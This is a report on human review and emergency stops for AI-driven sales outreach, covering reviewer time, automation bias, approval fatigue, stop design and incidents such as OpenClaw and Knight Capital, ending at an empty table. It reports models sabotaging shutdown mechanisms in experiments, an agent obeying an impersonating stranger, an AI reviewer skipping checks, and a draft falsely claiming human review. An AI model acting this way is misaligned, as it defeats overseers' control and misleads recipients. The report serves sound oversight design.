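If the two reviewers read all 4,000 emails in their fourteen hours, they have 12.6 seconds for each, assuming they take no breaks and ignore the calls. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough to read 50 words, with no time left to compare a claim with the price list.

Careful checking takes far longer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, the reviewers would finish 186 emails a day, less than 5% of the total. To check every email, they would have to work 21 times as fast, which is probably unrealistic even though a sales email is simpler than a clinical note.

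Reviewers can instead read a random sample. If a share *p* of the emails is faulty, the chance that all *n* emails in the sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the emails are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. With a sample of that size, the reviewers can spend 168 seconds on each email.

Checking a sample can reveal a problem but does little to stop the faulty emails from going out. At a fault rate of one per cent, 40 of the 4,000 emails are faulty, and a sample of 300 will contain three of them on average. The other 37 will go out unless the agency holds the whole batch and somebody looks for them. If the three have a common cause, such as the expired discount, a text search will find the rest. If the model made a different false claim in each one, the reviewers will know roughly how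 often this happens but not which of the remaining emails are affected.

A clean sample doesn't rule out faults in the other emails, either. If one email in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 300 will contain no faulty emails about three times in four. Finding no faults in 300 emails is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 40 bad emails a day.

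All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty email they read. If they recognise only 31% of them, the chance that they catch at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 61%. The 31% was the success rate for one type of error in a large experiment.

### How often people notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables and had the rules for a correct answer on the screen.

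Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand and apply the rules. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, nearly four times as long as the insulation reviewers would have for an email, so they weren't rushing.

If outreach is similar, a reviewer will usually notice a misspelt name but often miss a promise about heating bills that breaks the client's policy on sales claims. The promise is more likely than the misspelling to lead to legal action.

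*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept the system's mistakes, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice problems the system missed. A reviewer makes the first kind of error if she approves an invented fact because the email reads well, and the second if she assumes an email is fine because Adobe's automatic quality check did not flag it.

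*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions led many radiologists to misjudge images they could otherwise read correctly. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

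*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. This is a reason for caution about review screens like Adobe's, which show the signals and sources behind a draft, because a tidy explanation may make the reviewer less likely to check the price list.

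*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdworking site, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on work resembling their own. A reviewer who knows the insulation business and has to deal with the complaints may therefore do better than Beck and colleagues' participants. However, the radiologists were also experts, and experience reduced the damage without eliminating it.

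### What users approve in practice

Companies that make AI coding agents have data on many more approvals. These agents write and run software, and many ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure of 93% of requests approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

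A reviewer can read every draft carefully and still have a high approval rate. If 1% of the insulation drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 99% of them. One of the people ITPro interviewed suggests that a company whose staff approve 99% of what the AI proposes probably has a rubber stamp, but the approval rate alone cannot distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who approves everything without reading it.

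Anthropic also reports that the same users who refuse 3% of requests to run a command reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, people seem willing to think when one decision covers a lot of work, which is an argument for putting reviewers' effort into the campaign and its instructions before asking them to read individual emails.

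Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after they had answered 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spends 12.6 seconds on each email finishes 50 in ten and a half minutes.

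Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated checker the default, and it reports that the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the 13.6% may well understate how carefully people check work they care about. The low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who had been clicking fastest.

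People did much better in Yan's study. Her counts imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked around 60% of the unwanted ones. One likely reason is that seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, so participants came across a problem every few minutes and had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers came across one dangerous command in a whole session. Neither study tested this explanation. An outreach queue with one bad email in a hundred is closer to Anthropic's conditions, and if this explanation is right, reviewers will become less reliable as the system improves and bad emails become rarer.

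### What happens when the queue grows

An agency that buys a faster system rarely hires proportionally more reviewers. The best evidence on what happens next comes from software development, where colleagues usually review each proposed code change before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company, who proposed 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with the help of AI.

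The volume of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on roughly three changes a month both before and after the increase, and nearly all of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have simply clicked approve on the rest.

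Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. Silent approval may have been good enough for many of those changes, or the AI reviewers the company introduced may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and that one company's experience, without random assignment, cannot settle the question. Mistakes in outreach are also harder to undo, because a developer can reverse a bad code change but a sender cannot take back an email that a homeowner has received.

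*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found a weaker version of the same pattern. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate for changes that did show traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors equal weight, so a few very busy contributors may account for most of it.

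### Signatures without review

American mortgage companies provide a well-known example of people approving documents in bulk without checking them. In many states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home, and it supports its claim with an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt. After the housing crash of 2007 and 2008, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, had far more cases than their staff could check. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts he was swearing to. His depositions became widely known in 2010, and newspapers called the practice "robo-signing". In 2012, the five largest servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

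With 21 eight-hour days in a month, Stephan had about one minute per document. The insulation reviewers would be working almost five times as fast. Their task is less serious than his, because he was giving evidence under oath and a family could lose its home. A sales email also contains less to check. But anyone who learns that two people approved 4,000 emails in a day can calculate how little time each email got, and a company that offers those approvals as proof of reasonable care may end up proving that it did not take reasonable care.

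Stephan would have signed the affidavits whether the figures were right or wrong, so his signature gave the court no reason to believe the figures. This was true even though many of the homeowners had fallen behind on their payments, as the mortgage companies said in their defence.

Software can now write both a message and the statement that a person reviewed it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft answer to a patient that ends by stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it. The draft included this line before anyone could have reviewed or edited it. In that example, the physician did take the job seriously and replaced the 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. But a hurried colleague could have sent the draft unread, and the patient would still have been told that someone had reviewed and edited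 it.

When an approval of this kind goes wrong, the person who gave it is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation at short notice. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

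Suppose a homeowner receives an email with a false promise about heating bills and complains to the insulation company. The software's log names the reviewer who approved the email at 11:42, but it may well not show that she had 12.6 seconds to read it, that nobody had given her the list of permitted claims, or that the campaign manager had set the daily volume. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By that standard, the manager should answer for the email before the reviewer does.

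Elish's idea comes from interpreting particular accidents, so it is little evidence of how often reviewers take the blame for other people's decisions. A reviewer is still to blame if she had the time, information and authority to refuse but approved a promise she knew was false. The company would normally have to pay whether or not the reviewer was to blame, but she could lose her job.

### Making review worth having

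People can be very good at reviewing when they have enough time and knowledge. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The closest equivalent to outreach reviewers is probably doctors and nurses who approve AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

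These clinicians know the patient and will have to deal with the consequences of a bad answer. The review found inconsistent time savings, as one would expect if they are really reading the drafts. An operator that wants this quality of review for 4,000 emails a day will have to pay for it or choose which emails get it.

Under **approval by risk**, a person approves the messages most likely to do harm, and the rest go out with lighter checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a version of this in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask a user for a simple confirmation or hand the action back so that the user can change the details. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets his coding agent run unattended on his own work but reviews each item that affects other teams.

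All outreach affects other people, so the agency needs a finer distinction. It might reserve human approval for complaints, unusual questions, replies that quote a price, and the first emails written from new instructions. Its 14 hours could then go as follows:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the contact list and instructions | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Approve emails picked out as risky | 120 | 3 | 360 |
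| Read a random sample of the other emails | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Listen to recorded calls | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The reviewers would see about a tenth of the emails, but they would have minutes for each instead of seconds. The random sample is there because the rule that picks out risky emails will miss some. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the sample's value with a simulation of checks on American food benefits. When the simulated AI caught only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing only the cases it flagged. When they also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way, 25 did. Those numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Yan's experiment tested a related idea on real people, and the standing rules made protection worse.

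The agency might use a second AI to pick out the risky emails, but AI reviewers also miss errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using checkers from different suppliers seems worthwhile. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something necessary. *For the record* reports that human reviewers also find omissions difficult. An email could be missing its unsubscribe link or the end date of a discount, and an ordinary program that searches for the required wording is a better safeguard against this than a human or AI reviewer.

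An AI reviewer may also skip checking when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up figures in a company's accounts before approving a draft, and its instructions gave the cost of a lookup and the cost of a missed error. In 96% of reviews, it checked either every line or none. It switched from checking none to checking all at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. With the same costs, it would not have checked any of a draft from a system with a 1% error rate.

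**Seeded checks** are drafts with known errors that a manager slips into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. Unlike the approval rate, the results can show whether a reviewer is attentive. They also help correct for missed errors when estimating the total from a sample. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, they are finding about 60% of errors. If they also find three real faults in a sample of 300 emails, the true number in the sample is probably nearer five, which suggests about 67 faulty emails in the day's 4,000 instead of 40.

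The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors the manager plants. If they are misspelt names, the reviewers will score well and still let false promises through. The software must also block every seeded email, even when a reviewer approves it. Beck and colleagues and Anthropic both used planted errors to measure how well people review. Neither tested whether people review more carefully when they expect planted errors, though that effect is the main reason for using them as a remedy.

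**Time floors** prevent a reviewer from approving a message until it has been on her screen for a set time. None of these studies tested one, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that people who took longer were more accurate but also rejected more correct answers. A reviewer who has to wait might not spend that time reading the message.

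A minimum review time may be more useful as a limit on volume. At 30 seconds an email, two reviewers can approve at most 1,680 a day, even if they barely read them. The agency then has to hire more reviewers, send fewer emails or admit that some go out unread. Without a minimum, it can keep giving the same reviewers more emails to approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating reviewers, and training them to recognise their own fatigue. It is a position paper based on earlier research, with no new trials. Anthropic found that testers became less vigilant as the session went on, which makes it plausible that rotation would help, but the study did not test rotation.

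Beck and colleagues ran a randomised test of one detail of the review screen, telling half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An operator that cares most about stopping bad emails should therefore let a reviewer reject a draft with one click and leave the rewriting to somebody else.

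**Pay** is the remaining remedy. A bonus for every hundred approvals gives a reviewer a reason to approve, so separating her pay from volume seems sensible, though the evidence for it is limited. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no consistent difference. The bonus was small, and most people had little chance of winning it. It also rewarded accuracy, whereas the proposal is to remove a reward for speed. Every participant received the same fee however long the task took, so even those offered the bonus could earn more per hour by hurrying. The experiment did not test hourly pay, which the insulation reviewers could receive.

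## Who may stop the system, and will it stop?

Reviewers who spend minutes on each email can read only about a tenth of what the insulation campaign sends, so some bad emails will reach people. How many depends on how quickly somebody can stop the sending. That person needs both permission and a working control, and can easily have one without the other. The insulation company may have a contractual right to halt the campaign at any time but have view-only access to the software. A systems administrator with the mail account's password could stop the emails in seconds but may think he isn't allowed to.

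*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts and lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI agent: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures to follow. The reviewer who found the expired discount had the information but none of the other three.

In outreach, missing authority may be a more common problem than missing technical means. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. When vehicles and robots caused harm that a stop could have limited, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them. When the harm came through information or money, as with deepfakes and fraud, somebody could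 usually intervene in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. Bad sales emails fall into this second group. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because an incident that somebody stops early is less likely to be reported.

### How many messages a delay lets out

Suppose that at 09:00 the agency loads the wrong file, a list of people who have asked not to be contacted. This is an easy mistake, because every operator has to keep such a file. The system starts emailing them at its usual 500 an hour, and at 10:00 one of them complains. If the reviewer may pause the campaign herself, she checks the complaint against the opt-out list and pauses the campaign at 10:20. About 167 emails go out between the complaint and the pause. If she has to wait for the client's marketing director, who is unavailable until 13:00, 1,500 go out after the complaint.

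The arithmetic is the same for any fault:

messages sent in error = sending rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

| What stops the emails | Minutes since 09:00 | Emails sent in error |
|---|---|---|
| Software pauses by itself after three replies from people on the opt-out list | 30 | 250 |
| The reviewer pauses at 10:20 | 80 | 667 |
| The reviewer pauses at 10:20, but the next 15 minutes of email have already gone to the mail server | 95 | 792 |
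| The client approves a pause at 13:00 | 240 | 2,000 |

If the phone numbers also come from the same file, the system places 100 AI calls by 10:20 and 300 by 13:00. Waiting for the client until 13:00 would therefore add 200 calls and, in the United States, $100,000 to $300,000 in possible claims, at $500 to $1,500 for each call without consent.

The formula assumes that the system spreads its emails over the day. If it sent all 4,000 at 09:00, a pause at 10:20 would achieve nothing, so spreading them out is itself a safeguard. Sending slowly to every new list for the first hour would help less than an operator might expect, because fewer emails also produce fewer complaints. If one recipient in 500 complains, the agency can expect to send about 500 emails before it reaches one who does, whatever the speed. A slow start only reduces the number sent while that recipient reads the email and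 the agency decides what to do.

It is better not to depend on complaints. An automatic check against the opt-out list when somebody loaded the file would have prevented every email sent in error.

### From trigger to restart

The operator should decide beforehand what should prompt a stop. The agency might write that any reviewer should pause a campaign on seeing a wrong price, an email to someone who has opted out, or three complaints in an hour. Otherwise the reviewer has to work out whether a problem is serious enough while emails go out every seven seconds. Perez distinguishes what evidence justifies a stop from whose knowledge counts. A reviewer on her first day can recognise a name from the opt-out list, so there is little reason to require a manager's judgement.

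A date can also trigger a stop. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that every AI agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. If the agency had put an expiry date on the discount in the system's instructions, the offer would have disappeared from the emails without anybody having to remember to remove it.

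Someone with the authority to stop the system has to be on duty whenever it is sending. The insulation campaign runs for eight hours and each of the two reviewers works for seven, so they need to stagger their shifts and take lunch at different times.

The person who stops the system also has to decide how much of it to stop.

| Scope of the stop | A fault it suits | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
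| One message | An invented fact about one homeowner | The same kind of invention in other emails |
| One list | People who have opted out | Emails to the same people from another list |
| One campaign | An expired discount in the instructions | The same discount in the client's other campaigns |
| One client | A client that can no longer do the work | Nothing in that client's name, if the stop covers every channel |
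| The whole system | A faulty software update or a stolen password | Messages already with the mail or phone supplier |

A broad stop is safer when nobody knows the cause of a problem, since the operator can narrow it later. But it halts messages that people want, such as the confirmation of a survey booked for the next morning. Some operators may only be able to make a broad stop. Perez recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, an agency whose software cannot pause a single list will have to stop the whole campaign.

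Queued messages are the easiest part of a stop to overlook. An email starts as a draft, waits on a schedule, passes to a mail server, and then reaches the recipient. A pause button in the outreach software may hold drafts and scheduled emails while the mail server keeps delivering what it has already received. If a control pauses only drafting, as HubSpot's pause on credits might, finished emails could still go out on schedule. The operator should find out which stages its pause button reaches, and the easiest way is to queue a few hundred emails to its own test addresses and press the button.

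Calls need a different kind of stop. If the software cuts off every AI call in progress, about four homeowners will hear the voice stop mid-sentence. Perez describes a similar problem in process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. The calling software could stop placing new calls and either let the current ones finish, transfer them to a person, or apologise and hang up. If the only fault is an out-of-date price, a transfer is kinder and may save the sale. If the homeowner had opted out, the software should apologise and end the call.

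The reviewer then has to confirm that the system has stopped. The word "Paused" on a screen shows only that the outreach software has accepted her command. More reliable checks are the mail server's own count of outgoing messages, which should stop rising, and the phone supplier's list of active calls, which should be empty within a few minutes. Both are worth checking even when the fault seemed to affect only one channel. Perez warns that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere, and a reviewer who has paused the emails may not realise that the system is still phoning people on the same list.

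### Why many may stop and few may restart

A reasonable suspicion is enough to stop the campaign, but to restart it safely, someone has to know what went wrong and that it has been fixed. In the wrong-list case, the 667 people already emailed will still be enrolled in a sequence after the file is removed. If that sequence has three follow-ups, the software will send them about 2,000 more emails after the restart. Someone also has to decide what happens to messages that came due during the pause. Software that tries to catch up after a three-hour pause could send 1,500 emails in a burst, some mentioning a deadline that has passed.

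It therefore makes sense for the campaign manager to hold the power to restart, perhaps with a second person who checks the list. Some software doesn't let an agency separate the power to stop from the power to restart. For example, an agency that gives junior staff AiSDR's "Campaign Viewer" role so they can stop a campaign also lets them restart it.

A restart can also be gradual. Anthropic brought its two models back in stages between late June and 1 July 2026, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Perez notes that legal rules on stopping AI barely cover restarts. The agency could similarly send 50 emails after a restart, read them all, and only then return to full speed.

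If many people can stop the system, some will do so by mistake. A false alarm that pauses the insulation campaign for 20 minutes delays 167 emails and 25 calls, nearly all of which can go out later that day. Suppose each delayed email costs the agency 1p in lost business and each email to someone who has opted out costs £1 in complaints and legal risk. Because the second cost is 100 times the first, pausing is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the fault is real is above about 1%. The reviewer should therefore pause even when she thinks the alarm is probably false.

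This calculation ignores the effect of frequent false alarms. Five 20-minute pauses would take about a fifth of the sending day, and a manager who has to investigate them all may begin restarting the system without looking, or remove the reviewers' power to pause it. Without that power, reviewers would have to let the next real fault continue until someone senior was free. A good response to repeated false alarms is to narrow the scope of the pause or improve the trigger.

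### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence lab, described losing control of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in her email account. The agent ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a messaging app. Her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), show that she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to.

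The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and reading it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep working. The instruction to wait was in that earlier part and was lost. The agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

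OpenClaw had a stop command. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to Yue saying that the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the task. Each of her messages contained something else, so the software did not recognise them as commands. A beta version released about two days after her post added to the list of accepted commands. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the software now treats "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" as commands and accepts exclamation marks. It still requires the phrase to stand alone, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the notes' examples.

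The account rests on Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer suggested the incident might not be real, since it seemed odd that she never typed "stop" by itself. The release notes don't mention her, but they show that the messages she says she typed would have failed before the update.

This was a personal deployment in which Yue was the agent's owner, operator and only victim. People can usually recover deleted emails from the trash, but an outreach system sends emails to other people, and its operator can't take them back. Her case still shows two ways a stop can fail, both of which could occur in an agency.

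The instruction to wait for approval was part of the text the model worked from, so it lasted only as long as that text did. An agency that writes "never send without approval" into its system's instructions relies on the same kind of instruction. Perez explains why this is weaker than it looks. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate, ordinary program with access to the mail account carries it out. If that program blocks any email without a recorded approval, the email won't be sent even if the model loses its instructions. If somebody withdraws the program's password or closes the account, nothing the model writes can be sent from that account.

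Firmer instructions may not help. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, and most became more likely to do so when the developer's standing instructions told them to allow shutdown. The researchers designed those tests to provoke resistance, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Nothing suggests that Yue's agent was resisting her. A stop outside the model works whether or not the model is resisting.

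But OpenClaw's stop command was already outside the model, at least in the sense that the program looked for particular words. It failed because the agent's owner did not know those words. A stop also has to be obvious to a frightened person and usable from wherever she is. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, and a reviewer at home may not be able to either. An agency could check this by asking each reviewer to stop a test campaign from the device she normally carries.

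The system also has to check who is telling it to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger, who had changed his display name to match the owner's, told it to. In outreach, thousands of strangers can write to the system. A homeowner who replies "stop" should stop receiving messages, but a reply reading "pause every campaign" should not affect anyone else. A button that requires a login handles both cases better than a typed command.

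Operators can't count on suppliers to tell them any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for information about emergency stops and about whether users can revoke their approval. By Perez's account, the developers of the 30 agents it covered disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

### Toyota's andon cord

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the *andon* cord in Toyota's car factories as a model for protecting people who say no. They say that any worker can pull the cord and stop the whole factory, and that nobody may punish them for it. The real mechanism is more gradual. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp and calls the supervisor, while the line continues to the end of the current job. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026)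 describes an early version with a yellow light that called for help and a red one that came on if the line had to stop. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that the alert halts production automatically, but the company's reply to a reader's question on the same page confirms that the team leader first has time to fix the problem.

The delay makes sense in a car factory because the car is still in the building, and stopping between jobs keeps the different parts of the line synchronized. In outreach, an email goes out every seven seconds. If the reviewer's alarm only called a supervisor, and the supervisor took five minutes to arrive, about 42 more emails would go out. The outreach system should therefore stop first and then call the supervisor. A car worker also handles every car that passes her station, whereas the reviewer sees only a fraction of the emails and may notice a fault long after it began.

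The question of whether people use their power to stop the line carries over better to automated outreach. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at Ford. The plants may have differed in size and in what counted as a pull, but it is hard to believe that Toyota's workers met a thousand times as many faults.

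Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, argues that a worker who pulls the cord immediately draws attention to herself and brings a supervisor over. If she doesn't pull it, the defect turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't attributed to anyone. He says her choice depends on how the supervisor behaves in the first few seconds, especially if it was a false alarm and not her first. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured effect, but it fits the reviewer's situation well. If the reviewer pauses the insulation campaign over a false alarm, the log shows her name and the manager may have to explain the lost hour to the client. Otherwise, 500 emails an hour go out under somebody else's name.

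A stop button can go unused even when anyone may press it. Perez describes a man who fell and got trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though it required no permission or expertise, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An agency that gives its reviewers a pause button should therefore have them practise using it, and should thank them even when a pause turns out to be unnecessary.

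### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have the opposite problem, because their systems can do enormous damage before anyone can stop them. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old program, unused since 2003, which could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades.

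Knight had several chances to stop it sooner. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened at 9:30, the first at about 8:01, but staff did not generally read such messages. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The main risk screen relied on people watching it but did not show them the limits.

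Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, but Knight left the system connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that it needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In the formula's terms, Knight detected the problem quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes on a decision it could have made in advance.

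Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The *market access rule*, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Because of a drafting error, the certificate that Knight's chief executive had signed five months earlier confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

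The rule's most useful idea for outreach is to put a control at the last step before release. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check immediately before orders left for the market, although the firm had several earlier in the process. An agency that compares each address with the opt-out list just before sending will catch the wrong file however it entered the system. It can also set the campaign to pause if more emails are sent than there are people on the approved list.

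The comparison fails in other ways. A broker can set a dollar limit on its losses, but an agency has no similar figure for detecting that 4,000 well-written emails are going to the wrong people, because each email looks normal and the total is exactly what the agency planned. Knight also had a strong reason to stop because it was losing its own money, whereas a bad outreach campaign harms recipients first, and the agency may be earning a fee while it continues. Finally, a broker can sell shares it bought by mistake, as Knight did at a terrible price, but nobody can take back an email or a phone call.

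### What the EU AI Act requires

Sales outreach has no equivalent of the market access rule. The closest European provisions are the EU AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it, including by bringing it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

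These duties cover the means of stopping the system and part of the right to stop it. Perez criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may restart. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

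The two articles were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

Ordinary sales outreach, such as selling insulation, will usually fall outside these duties even then, because it is not among the listed uses, which cover areas such as education, employment, credit scoring, policing and border control. But a recruiter's system that targets job advertisements at particular people is on the list, and so is a system meant to influence how people vote. Emotion recognition is listed too, so a voice agent that inferred from a homeowner's tone whether she was annoyed could become high-risk even if it only sold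 insulation.

Consent and opt-out laws don't require the agency to build a pause button, but it still needs a way to stop the system. Each further message to someone who has opted out may count as another breach, so any delay in stopping could increase the agency's liability.

### Four conditions for a believable stop

A client can't see from outside whether its agency's stop works, and any agency will say that it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues set four conditions for judging whether such an arrangement is real: a named person with authority, the date on which the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They also accept an admission that nobody has used or tested the stop, though they regard a stop that has never been used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They wrote the conditions for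 companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but say that businesses using the models should answer the same questions.

| Condition | What the agency could tell the client | How it could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
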